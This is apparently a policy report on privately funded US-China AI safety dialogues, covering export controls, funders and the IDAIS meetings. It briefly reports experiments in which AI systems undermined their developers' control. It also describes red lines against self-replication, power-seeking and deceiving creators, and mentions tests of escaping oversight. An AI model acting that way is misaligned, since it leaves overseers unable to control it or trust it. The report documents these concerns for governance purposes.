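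The academy called for the decision to be reversed. It said that its research is publicly accessible and that it has taken part in international dialogues on AI safety (Cheng, 2025, *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*). It also objected to the listing of a "private non-profit scientific research institution", according to ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*. These points do not fully answer the accusation, since an army can use a public model and a non-profit can do defence work. BIS gave its reasons in a few lines and published no evidence with them.

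Exporters need a licence to send the academy anything subject to the EAR, including everyday items that other Chinese institutes can receive freely, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. The requirement also covers some foreign-made items, so buying equipment outside the United States may not avoid it. A committee of officials from several departments can add an organisation to the list by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

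Even so, Americans may keep working with the academy on open research. BIS states that a collaboration limited to fundamental research "cannot be subject to the Entity List's licensing requirements", though the partners may need a licence if they also exchange controlled items. American scientists can attend a meeting at the academy, discuss published work and write an open paper with its staff. The listing restricts the supply of items, not payments, so it does not by itself stop a foundation from paying for the meeting room. For federal grants, however, NSF's draft ban uses the Entity List to exclude research partners altogether.

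BIS (2025) had also added several companies belonging to Zhipu, a Chinese developer of large language models, to the list that January. Funders may soon have to check who owns a partner as well. Under the Affiliates Rule, described by BIS (2025), Entity List restrictions would automatically apply to any organisation at least half owned by listed organisations, such as a start-up in which the academy held a majority share. BIS suspended the rule in November 2025, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension through 10 January 2027. A shipment to such a start-up that needed no licence before then might need one afterwards.

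### Chips, rented computing and model weights

Sending advanced AI chips to China requires a licence, but for years renting out time on the same chips did not. BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy the chips could therefore use them in a data centre in another country.

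BIS narrowed this opening on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre if it knows the centre will provide "significant" computing power to an organisation that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to bring remote access into line with the existing limits on shipping chips.

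Wiley puts the threshold at more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. One H100, an Nvidia chip widely used in AI research, rates about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. An experiment on an existing open model might need eight H100s. But the threshold applies to the total a customer receives, so a small safety project could form part of a large Chinese company's allocation.

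The licence requirement applies to chip suppliers, and data centres must investigate their customers. A foundation that pays a modest cloud bill has neither duty, although the data centre may question it or reject the project. BIS's November rule concerns overseas data centres and appears to leave a gap for those in the United States. In June 2026, two members of Congress complained that foreign adversaries could rent restricted chips from US-based cloud providers, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Their Cloud Security Act would let those providers voluntarily report suspected misuse.

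Export controls also affect some countries that are not under an arms embargo. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass them on. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exclusion for qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States. A Brazilian university would not qualify, so a supplier would need a licence to send it a server with these chips even if an American charity had paid.

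Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model and alter it. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 included a control on the unpublished weights of the most powerful models. BIS said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and its November 2026 rule formally rescinds it, including the control on weights. The EAR's general rules still apply. Openly published weights are outside the EAR. Unpublished weights are probably software or technology. If so, a developer would need a licence to send them to the Beijing Academy.

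Letting a partner query a model is easier than sending the weights. According to Wiley, BIS has historically not treated foreigners' use of software on an American server as an export, as long as they cannot download the software and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology. By the same reasoning, a Chinese researcher could test a confidential American model through a web page without the test counting as an export.

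### Three cases

Suppose the professor has foundation money for the benchmark and is considering two Chinese partners. One works at a university that isn't on any list, and the other works at the Beijing Academy.

**Discussing a published paper** needs no licence, whether the partner is in Boston or Beijing. But if someone asks how the researchers got the method to work, the answer may need one, depending on its source. The fundamental research exclusion covers an answer drawn from open research that the professor intends to publish. An engineer from an AI company who answers from confidential work may be releasing technology, and would need a licence to give that answer to the academy's staff. Organisers of a mixed meeting should therefore brief academics and company employees differently.

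**Sharing unpublished evaluation results.** If the professor plans to publish everything and has accepted no restrictions, the results can go to both partners before publication. If an AI company gave the professor early access to an unreleased model under a confidentiality agreement, however, the results are proprietary. The professor could probably still send them to the unlisted university without an export licence if they contain nothing on the control list and serve no forbidden use, though the company might object under the contract. Sending the academy any technology or software would require a licence, which BIS would probably refuse. A score alone may not count as technology, because it contains no information about how to build anything. The test code and prompts that produced the score are much more likely to count.

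The professor needs a licence to ship a server with advanced chips to either partner. Renting eight chips in an American data centre for the unlisted university is probably lawful, because nothing is shipped and the amount is far below the new threshold. Doing the same for the academy is riskier because, although remote computing may not be an export, a downloaded program or an unpublished software tool would be, and both would need a licence. The simplest solution is for the academy's researchers to send their test questions to the professor, who runs them and publishes the answers.

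### What rivals can share at acceptable risk

An exchange can be lawful but still unwise, such as discussing a published method for getting a model to reveal how to make a pathogen. Yet sending the academy even a harmless method for spotting odd behaviour in a model may require a licence if the method is confidential. Funders therefore need to consider whether a project's subject is safe to share, as well as whether sharing it is legal.

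Guest and Williams (2024) looked for subjects that Americans and Chinese could discuss without much risk of spreading knowledge that helps a rival build more dangerous systems, or of revealing, against a government's wishes, how capable its country's AI already is. In *Topics for track IIs*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, they found many suitable subjects in governance, such as lessons from national regulation, "red lines" that developers should not cross, and ways to keep dangerous systems from third countries.

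Among technical subjects, they favoured methods that make AI safer without making it much more useful, such as those for preventing harmful interactions between AI systems, discouraging systems from seeking power, and detecting abnormal behaviour. Human feedback in training is a harder case, because it makes models both safer and more useful.

Guest and Williams also warn that people can disclose information by accident. If an engineer mentions that a company has begun testing for a particular danger, listeners may infer that its models now pose that danger. A topic that is safe to publish on can therefore still be sensitive in conversation. The brief does not cover whether attending a meeting makes participants easier targets for espionage, which a security officer would want to know.

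Bucknall and colleagues considered joint research as well as discussion. They chose four areas in which cooperation was already emerging or had prominent supporters, and judged each against four risks. The first area, verification, means checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power was used to train it. Protocols are written standards and good practice, including common definitions of an AI incident. Infrastructure covers shared computers and software tools, and evaluations test what models can do and how safe they are.

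| Area | Advances AI capabilities generally | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes sensitive information | Gives an opportunity for sabotage or misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

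They conclude that protocols and verification are better suited to cooperation than the other two areas, though they do not advise against those. Writing a standard mostly organizes existing knowledge. Partners building a verification tool could hide a flaw in it and later fake compliance, but open code and bug bounties would make that harder. A shared computing cluster, by contrast, can be used for almost anything, including work its sponsors never intended.

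These ratings are the judgement of 22 researchers at Western institutions. They leave out the benefits of cooperation, so a moderate risk could still be worth taking. Some of the researchers worked at the Safe AI Forum, which organises IDAIS, and one of them had advised Guest and Williams, so the two studies are not fully independent.

The studies mostly agree about evaluations once the tests are divided by subject. Guest and Williams include evaluations among their lower-risk topics. They recommend sharing tests of whether a model can escape human oversight, but would hold back tests of offensive abilities such as help with bioweapons, because testers often have to draw out the ability to measure it. Bucknall and colleagues have the same worry about biological and cyber tests. Their example is telling a model to "think step by step", which began as a way to get better answers and later became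 part of how some products work. Tests of escape also have this problem, since a method that shows how well a model acts alone could help someone build a better autonomous agent.

Neither ranking matches the legal tests well. Verification is politically a good subject for rivals to work on together, but checking how much computing power a country has used may require detailed knowledge of advanced chips, and some of that technology is on the control list. Work on the hardware side of verification could therefore need a licence, whereas a joint paper on incident reporting would not.

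### Legal barriers and institutional caution

The clearest legal barriers to safety work concern advanced chips for China and unpublished software or know-how for listed organisations. A university needs a licence to supply these, but the EAR do not require it to forbid staff to attend an open workshop because a Beijing Academy scientist will be there.

Institutions have reasons to be more cautious than the law requires. Even unintentional violations of the EAR can bring civil penalties, and deliberate ones can bring up to 20 years in prison. A careful legal opinion takes up a noticeable part of a dialogue's small budget, and a university gains little from approving the meeting. A foundation can help by paying for the legal advice, or by asking BIS for an advisory opinion early enough to use the answer.

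It is hard to tell how much safety work has been lost to caution and how much to the law. BIS keeps licence applications confidential, and when a university lawyer stopped a project early, nobody applied for a licence. The ties that universities cut after the Pentagon's audits are weak evidence about export controls, because those universities were protecting their federal funding.

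## Private funders, their grants and their limits

The best-documented recipient of private funding for meetings with Chinese scientists is the Safe AI Forum, a small American non-profit that runs the IDAIS meetings. The Packard Foundation, a large Californian charity, gave it 12-month grants of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for the meetings, according to the foundation's grant page, *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*.

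Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, gave $500,000 for IDAIS in 2024. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which manages much of his giving, records the grant in its *Initiative Committee* list. Tallinn gave the forum another $580,000 in the fund's regular grant round that year.

The largest documented sum came from Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025. It mainly directs the money of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. According to Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totalling $1,167,513 for the forum's work on AI policy.

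Founders Pledge has spread smaller grants among several organisers. Early grants included $100,000 for the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue and €115,000 for a session on AI and biological risks. Its *2025 Impact Report* lists three more grants for US-China talks on AI and one for a dialogue among the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Founders Pledge also coordinated $300,000 for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, whose plans included track 2 dialogues on the extreme risks of advanced AI.

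| Funder | Recipient | Amount | Year | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packard Foundation | Safe AI Forum | $300,000 | 2025 | IDAIS |
| Packard Foundation | Safe AI Forum | $150,000 | 2026 | Core support for IDAIS |
| Jaan Tallinn, Survival and Flourishing Fund | Safe AI Forum | $500,000 | 2024 | General support of IDAIS |
| Jaan Tallinn, regular round | Safe AI Forum, through FAR.AI | $580,000 | 2024 | General support |
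| Coefficient Giving | Safe AI Forum | $1,167,513 | Not stated | AI policy work (two grants) |
| Founders Pledge | Brookings | $100,000 | Not stated | US-China AI dialogue |
| Founders Pledge | INHR and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association | €115,000 | Not stated | Session on AI and biological risks |
| Founders Pledge | INHR | $200,000 | 2025 | US-China talks on AI and biosecurity, and on advanced AI |
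| Founders Pledge | Institute for Security and Technology | $140,000 | 2025 | Planning new US-China talks |
| Founders Pledge | Hoover Institution, with Brookings | $50,000 | 2025 | Briefing US officials on the Brookings dialogue |
| Founders Pledge and other donors | Carnegie Endowment | $300,000 | Not stated | Policy work, including track 2 dialogues |
| Founders Pledge | Center for a New American Security | $250,000 | 2025 | Dialogue with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan |
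| Berggruen Institute and Minderoo Foundation | Brookings | Not stated | Several years | Brookings-Tsinghua AI dialogue |

The Carnegie grant paid for much besides dialogue, and the Center for a New American Security's talks have no Chinese participants. Without those two grants, the known amounts total about $3.3 million.

That figure is too high in one respect, because it includes general support for the Safe AI Forum, which pays for IDAIS but also for the research, workshops and advice to other non-profits described in the Forum's *Our mission*. But it leaves out whatever Berggruen and Minderoo paid for the longest-running dialogue. If that dialogue's twelve rounds cost the usual $100,000 to $300,000 each, they would add $1.2 million to $3.6 million, so the true total could be twice the documented one. The figure also omits free venues, unpaid participants' time and gifts from donors who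 publish nothing.

By comparison, FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, secured commitments of more than $30 million in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). That is about nine times the $3.3 million documented for the dialogues over several years. The comparison exaggerates how neglected the dialogues are, because FAR.AI is doubling its research staff to more than 30 people and must pay them all year. At the usual cost per session, $3.3 million would fund 11 to 33 sessions.

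### Would governments have paid?

Foundations also pay for US-China talks that have nothing to do with AI. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, which is separate from the Carnegie Endowment, gave $400,000 for a two-year track 2 dialogue on Taiwan. The Ford Foundation's *Core support for its Foreign Policy program to organize Track II dialogues* records a $270,000 grant, approved in September 2019, for Brookings to hold discreet talks on the whole US-China relationship. Private funding is normal for this kind of diplomacy, and export controls on AI chips cannot explain either grant.

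One reason is that governments want to be able to disown the results. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, a former White House official who takes part in the Brookings dialogue, describes track 2 as a place to explore ideas while governments keep "total deniability". A government that had paid for the meeting would find it harder to disown the results.

After the United States and China suspended many government-funded academic programmes, five foundations, including Ford and the Luce Foundation, paid for fellowships to keep some exchange going through the next academic year. They called it a "one-time commitment" and hoped it would inspire governments to resume their own programmes. This is the clearest case in this report of philanthropy filling a gap left by governments, but the fellowships were for general academic exchange.

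### How a grant reaches a meeting

Tallinn's two grants to the Safe AI Forum in 2024 were made through different processes. The $500,000 grant came from the Initiative Committee, in which Tallinn and two advisers discuss possible grants with two to five anonymous voters at a time. The committee chooses recipients itself rather than taking applications. It provides an email address but says it will not normally reply.

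In the regular round, organisations apply. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* explains how the round worked the following year. Twelve evaluators each estimated how much good each applicant would do with more money, and revised their estimates after discussing them. Tallinn decided how far to defer to each evaluator. Software combined the two sets of judgements into proposed grants, which Tallinn could adjust. An organiser therefore needs to persuade a few evaluators, some of them anonymous, and one donor.

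The $580,000 went to FAR.AI on the forum's behalf under fiscal sponsorship, in which an established charity receives money for a project that does not yet have charitable status and takes legal responsibility for how the project spends it. The Safe AI Forum began inside FAR.AI in 2023. Its founders, Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, had worked with FAR.AI on the first IDAIS meeting, in Oxford. *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks* dates the separation to the second half of 2024, while *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) announced in May 2025 that the transfer was complete. Both can be true if the forum first gained its own charitable status and then moved its activities. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, joined the new organisation's board in a personal capacity.

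FAR.AI's sponsorship let the dialogues start before the forum had accountants, an employment system or a tax exemption. It also made FAR.AI responsible for any mistake the project made in China.

**Tax.** An American foundation can give to an American public charity such as the Safe AI Forum with little paperwork, and the charity can then buy a Chinese professor's plane ticket. To pay a foreign organisation directly, the foundation has two main options. It can establish that the recipient is equivalent to an American public charity, usually with written advice from a tax lawyer. Or it can exercise "expenditure responsibility", which means investigating the recipient, signing an agreement on how it may use the money, collecting reports and telling the Internal Revenue Service about the grant. A private foundation that does neither generally owes a 20 percent tax on the grant. Similar rules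 apply to donor-advised funds. A state university such as Tsinghua may count as part of a foreign government, in which case the foundation can skip most of these steps.

A donor cannot avoid the rules by using an American charity as a conduit. The charity must control the money and be free to refuse to pass it on. Direct grants to China are still possible. The Ford Foundation's grant record *For a series of Track II dialogues and research projects* lists $209,000 in 2021 for a company in Beijing.

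The funder or organiser then checks the hosts, participants and banks against the US Treasury's sanctions list of blocked people and organisations. Whatever their intentions, Americans may not pay or provide services to anyone on the list or any organisation that blocked parties own by half or more. The list names far fewer Chinese parties than the Entity List, which does not restrict payments. A foundation should pay for its American guests' travel itself if any of them has an NSF grant, because NSF's draft ban limits outside support.

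China also imposes sanctions, and in 2023 it barred Chinese universities and other organisations from exchanges with the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington. An organiser that wants a politically broad American delegation may therefore have to leave out people whom Beijing will not meet.

**Chinese law.** A law in force since 2017 governs the activities of foreign non-governmental organisations in mainland China. A foreign charity can either register an office with the police, which requires a Chinese government body as its sponsor, or run a temporary activity of up to a year through an approved type of Chinese partner. The partner normally has to file the plans with the police at least 15 days in advance. Chinese organisations may not accept money for activities in the mainland from a foreign charity that has done neither. Exchanges between foreign and Chinese universities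 or research institutes follow other rules, but a foundation or a non-profit like the Safe AI Forum cannot assume this exception covers it.

Meeting elsewhere avoids most of this procedure, though Chinese academics still need their employers' permission to travel. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams have met in neutral countries, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, which mentions a ninth meeting in Munich. Meeting on neutral ground also keeps either side from appearing to be the other's guest.

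The Safe AI Forum held its third dialogue in Venice in September 2024, while it was still a project of FAR.AI. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) names the Berggruen Institute as the forum's partner and the Casa dei Tre Oci, the institute's Venetian base, as the venue. Guests at the three-day dialogue included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. Tallinn's general support would have gone into the same budget as other donors' money, so an outsider cannot tell which donor paid for which expense.

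### What Chinese hosts contribute

Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy jointly runs the Brookings dialogue, providing researchers for the meetings and staff to prepare them. In August 2026 it also published its own report, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. The Beijing Academy hosted IDAIS before the academy was listed.

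Chinese hosts also provide invitations that senior Chinese scientists or retired generals can safely accept, and Western donors cannot buy these. A well-connected host knows whom to ask and how to get permission, and can report the results to officials afterwards.

The Western half of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue is privately funded, but the Chinese half may not be. Tsinghua is a state university, so China's public budget presumably covers part of the cost. Counting only Western grants makes philanthropy look more important than it is.

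### Dependence on a few donors

Coefficient Giving and Tallinn supplied about two-thirds of the documented $3.3 million, and 83 percent of the documented money for the Safe AI Forum. Both also support FAR.AI. Packard and Tallinn also both back the AI Safety Fund, a pooled research fund described in the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. If an organiser loses the confidence of one of these donors, the others may hear about it.

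A field can lose such a donor quickly, as happened in nuclear security. The MacArthur Foundation was the field's largest private funder when it announced in 2021 that it would leave, with its last grants ending around 2023. In 2015 it had begun a time-limited programme to reduce the world's stocks of material usable in nuclear weapons, and outside evaluators doubted that the programme would reach its goal. By common estimates, private funding for nuclear security fell from about $50 million a year to about $30 million. Russia invaded Ukraine between the announcement and the exit, so the danger had not fallen along with the funding.

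Other funders have replaced only part of the money. Founders Pledge, the Carnegie Corporation of New York and two others set up a joint consortium in 2025. According to Carnegie, the consortium's first call drew nearly 500 applications, and it chose 12 projects to share $5.44 million.

The dialogues on AI would be easier to rescue than the nuclear organisations, because one new donor could replace Packard's 2025 grant without much strain, but they would have less time to find that donor. Many nuclear organisations had decades of history and several sources of income when MacArthur left, whereas the Safe AI Forum has been fully independent only since 2025. A dialogue that misses two meetings may also lose participants who took years to recruit.

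Funding already shows signs of shifting. Packard's second grant was half the size of its first. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's published 2025 recommendations totaled $34.33 million and did not include the Safe AI Forum, though the forum may not have applied. They included $719,000 for the Oxford China Policy Lab, a research group, but $239,000 of that depended on gifts from other donors.

Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund introduced matching pledges in 2025, partly so that recipients would rely less on its money, and gave applicants who accepted them a boost in its evaluations. It had already tried to guide other donors with *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round*, which showed how its evaluators would divide another $5 million or $10 million if someone offered it. Matching helps organisations that can find a second donor, but those running discreet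 dialogues with China can say little about their work in a public appeal.

### Small grants and unspent money

Founders Pledge argues that a cheap dialogue is not necessarily good value. Senior people may decline an uncomfortable trip, and organisers told the charity that the most candid conversations happen over dinner or at the bar, after Chinese participants have read out their prepared statements. The charity therefore defends spending on good hotels and business-class flights. It also suggests funding the same participants for several years so that they come to trust one another, which a 12-month grant does not easily allow.

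But the money for longer grants may exist. Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, which covers nuclear and biological dangers as well as AI, received $8.25 million in 2025 and granted $1.68 million. In early December it had $7.46 million available, more than twice the documented total for the AI dialogues. The fund says that much of the money arrived late in the year and that it needs reserves for sudden crises. Even so, its balance suggests that good organisers, willing participants and staff to assess proposals may be scarcer than money.

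Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes the fund's next five grants, worth more than $1 million in total. None was for a US-China dialogue. FAR.AI received $500,000 and the non-profit Apart Research $200,000, both to help the EU's AI regulator test whether models manipulate people, before its new powers took effect in August. That deadline could reasonably explain the choice, which also shows that dialogues compete for the same private money as safety work that a public body needs urgently.

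### Political scrutiny

A foundation does not depend on federal grants, so the Pentagon cannot threaten it as it threatened 30 universities in August. Congress can still demand its documents, call its staff to testify and question its tax exemption. House committees have investigated American advocacy groups over money from a donor living in Shanghai. In November 2024 Senator Ted Cruz asked the Justice Department about possible foreign influence on American AI policy. He singled out the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group that was later recommended for $756,000 in Tallinn's 2025 funding round. A foundation's lawyers would notice the House investigations and Cruz's request, although neither concerned a scientific dialogue with China.

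Critics can also point to the donors' business interests. Tallinn and Moskovitz were early investors in Anthropic, one of the leading American AI developers. Minderoo's founder, Andrew Forrest, made his fortune from Fortescue, an iron ore company that sells mostly to China and so has an interest in calm relations. None of this shows that the donors influenced what anyone said at a meeting. A dialogue would be easier to defend if its donors had no stake in AI or trade with China, but there may be no such donors willing to fund one.

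Founders Pledge has responded partly by trying to win over the people most likely to object. It gave the Institute for Security and Technology a grant to plan talks that would appeal to the Trump administration. The $50,000 for Hoover, which has close ties to Republicans, helped the Brookings team brief administration officials it might not otherwise have reached.

Founders Pledge responds to concerns about espionage by saying that it does not want to help anyone pass on non-public information. It recommends questioning participants after a meeting and checking what they heard against other evidence, such as data on chip supplies. These are sensible precautions against being misled, but they do less to stop an American engineer from revealing non-public information.

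### Who sets the agenda

Donors can influence a dialogue before it starts by choosing its subject. Founders Pledge says of promising projects, "When these projects don't exist, we create them", and its 2025 grant to INHR focused the talks on biosecurity and advanced AI. The Initiative Committee likewise funds ideas its own members propose. Both funders worry most about catastrophes, so an organiser who wanted Chinese and American experts to discuss workplace surveillance would probably need a different funder.

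A funder can choose a meeting's subject without dictating its conclusions. Hinton and Bengio were warning about extreme risks in public before the Venice meeting, so its funding does not explain their view. The choice of guests could matter more. A funder that supports only scientists who already agree about the danger will get a joint statement more easily than one that also invites sceptics, but the statement will be weaker evidence of what scientists in the two countries think.

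Donors also attend the meetings. Forrest gave opening remarks at a public session of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue in January 2025, according to the programme for Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official at Brookings, said that the talks "would not be possible without the support of the Minderoo Foundation", according to *‘No Harm to Citizens’*, a news report on the session. The remark is a fair indication of how much the organisers felt they owed to Minderoo, though people tend to be generous when thanking a donor in public, and Founders Pledge and Berggruen had also funded the dialogue.

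The form of a grant affects how much control the donor keeps. Packard's 2026 grant was for "core support", which generally lets the recipient decide how to spend the money within its mission. A grant for one session on a named topic gives the donor more control, because the organiser needs permission or another grant if participants want to discuss something else.

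## Privately funded dialogues between Western and Chinese scientists

In 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the physicist Albert Einstein called on scientists from both sides of the Cold War to meet about the danger of nuclear weapons. Two years later Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-born industrialist, paid for 22 scientists to gather in his home village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, and the Pugwash conferences have continued ever since. Their best-known contribution was to the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963. The Soviet Union objected to letting foreign inspectors check whether a tremor was an earthquake or a secret nuclear test, so Pugwash participants proposed using sealed seismic detectors, or "black boxes". According to Founders Pledge, President Kennedy's science adviser and the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission both credited Pugwash with a breakthrough. The treaty left underground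 tests legal and did not use the boxes, but the idea had helped move deadlocked talks forward. The conferences shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize.

### How a dialogue works

Guest and colleagues published their manual for organisers of AI safety dialogues on 31 October 2023, the day of the first IDAIS meeting. Fynn Heide, one of the three authors, had helped set up that meeting, so the manual is a fair guide to what the organisers intended.

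An organiser begins with the guest list. The manual recommends people who want to make AI safer and will keep to the rules of the meeting. It also suggests inviting some people from third countries, so that the event feels less like a contest between the United States and China. In a recurring series, the organiser must decide how many guests to replace each time, because new guests widen the network but guests need to return to build trust with one another.

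Critics object that Chinese participants are not independent of the state. Guest and colleagues agree that Chinese participants usually have closer ties to their government than the Americans do, and that this may limit what they can say. Guest and colleagues also describe the Beijing Academy, which calls itself private, as a quasi-governmental body funded by the central and Beijing city governments. Fu Ying, who has signed at least three IDAIS statements, is a former vice foreign minister, so her signature is weak evidence of what Chinese experts think in private. But Soviet scientists at Pugwash also had closer government ties than their American colleagues, and they used those ties to carry ideas to Soviet leaders. A funder who wants to influence Chinese policy would gain little from inviting professors who have no influence with officials.

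The manual suggests holding dialogues in a country on fairly good terms with both sides, such as Singapore or Switzerland. IDAIS has met three times in Europe and twice in China, but never in the United States.

The discussions are closed. Under the Chatham House Rule, guests may repeat what they heard but may not reveal who said it. Facilitators supply facts, point out when people are talking past each other, and split the group up if it gets stuck. The manual advises against treating the meeting as a negotiation. Guests who approach it as a joint investigation may agree on technical questions even if they disagree about US-China relations.

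To keep useful technical knowledge from leaking, Guest and colleagues propose choosing careful participants, forbidding technical specifics and keeping the discussion to concepts. These precautions rely on the participants' discretion, since no organiser can monitor every conversation. But Americans learn from the talks too. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former officials value official AI safety talks for the insight they give Washington into China's advances and vulnerabilities. The same argument applies to unofficial talks.

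IDAIS guests turn their discussions into a joint statement and present it to people in power. The series' own account, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, reports that they presented the Beijing statement to senior Chinese officials and chief executives, and the Venice statement to a group of policymakers. It describes no similar meeting with officials in Washington. American guests have to be careful about their role because the Logan Act of 1799 makes some unauthorised negotiations with foreign governments a crime.

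Publishing a statement may help even if it contains nothing new. Suppose each government would accept a burdensome safety rule, but only if it expected the other to do the same. They may then both go without a rule they want because neither knows what the other would do. Guest and colleagues hope that a public record of shared concern among experts would make this outcome less likely. For that to work, each government must believe that the other side's experts have some influence on policy.

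### Five meetings of IDAIS

The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, the day before the British government's AI Safety Summit. Its conveners were Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua, a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu. The participants called for coordinated global action on AI safety research and governance. They wanted governments to register the most capable models, developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and public funders to devote a similar share to it.

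Geoffrey Hinton, Fu Ying and executives from the Chinese developers Zhipu and ByteDance were among those who signed a proposed set of "red lines" for AI in Beijing in March 2024. Silicon UK reported that, under the proposal, no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, or unduly increase its own power. The proposal would also prohibit systems that deceive their creators or help people build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks.

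The Venice statement of September 2024 proposed ways to enforce these limits. Developers would have to show their own governments that a system would not cross the Beijing red lines, and countries could restrict market access for those that broke global standards, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. The signatories wanted an international body to coordinate emergency plans and incident reporting. They also asked states, companies and philanthropists to fund independent research on verification.

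By the Shanghai meeting in July 2025, the scientists could cite experiments in which existing AI systems had undermined their developers' attempts to control them. They called for mandatory safety tests before release and monitoring afterwards, red lines that an international body could verify, and research on systems that are safe by design.

Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative co-hosted the fifth meeting at the Royal Society in London in April 2026. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) confirms that all four founders attended. This time the main subject was people who misuse AI. The signatories predicted that groups or individuals with very few resources would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year.

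Their proposals were more detailed than before and appear in full in Tsinghua AIR's *Preventing AI-Driven Attacks from Causing Widespread Harm to Society* (2026). Governments and developers would write into a legal agreement the levels of hacking ability that trigger testing and, if necessary, a delayed release. Defenders would get early access to new models so they could repair weaknesses first. Companies that make synthetic DNA would have to screen their orders. Developers who plan to publish a model's weights would filter dangerous biological knowledge out of its training data. The signatories mentioned loss of control only as a later danger.

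The demands became easier for rival governments to accept as they became more specific. The Venice signatories wanted a new international body, but in London they asked the leading AI countries to build "domestic capacity" to test models, which each country could do without showing the other its most sensitive tests. Criminals and terrorists with powerful cyberweapons would also threaten both governments, whereas a limit on developing advanced AI might cause one of them to lose its lead.

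Some critics complain that the same people attend each time. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the signatories of the first four statements, so this can be checked for those four. The counts below exclude Safe AI Forum staff. With staff excluded, that list has 27 names for Venice. It omits Ya-Qin Zhang, but *International Dialogues on AI Safety* includes Zhang among the Venice signatories, which brings the total to 28.

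| Meeting | Signatories | Signing for the first time | From the Beijing Academy or Zhipu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, 2023 | 18 | 18 | 1 |
| Beijing, 2024 | 23 | 13 | 4 |
| Venice, 2024 | 28 | 12 | 3 |
| Shanghai, 2025 | 29 | 11 | 0 |

Fifty-four people signed at least one of the four IDAIS statements, and 29 of them signed only one. Six signed all four: the four founders, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI. IDAIS therefore has a small permanent core but brings in many new people. How it chooses them is a bigger problem, because organisers who invite people already worried about AI cannot learn how common that worry is among Chinese scientists. IDAIS is also not purely a scientists' dialogue, since the Venice signatories included the president of the Berggruen Institute, which was a partner in the meeting, and an official of Singapore's technology regulator.

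The last column bears on whether export controls discourage this work. Zhipu companies and the Beijing Academy were on the Entity List by the end of March 2025. Nobody from either organisation signed the Shanghai statement that July, though the academy's founding chairman had signed all three earlier ones. The listing still allows open scientific exchange, but caution on either side could explain their absence. The change of host could also explain it. The academy hosted the Beijing meeting and presumably invited its own people, while two Shanghai institutes helped host the 2025 one. But academy staff had also signed at Oxford and Venice, where they were guests.

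### Other channels

Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, has counted 12 unofficial dialogues on AI between China and Western countries. An earlier count of eight since 2022 included only two about the safety and governance of the most advanced models.

The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue brings together experts on national security technology and focuses on military uses of AI. Guest and colleagues advise scientific dialogues to avoid that subject, because people tend to see one side's gain in national security as the other's loss. Yet by April 2024 the two teams had agreed that humans, not AI systems, must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. They also agreed that AI-enabled weapons should operate under appropriate human oversight.

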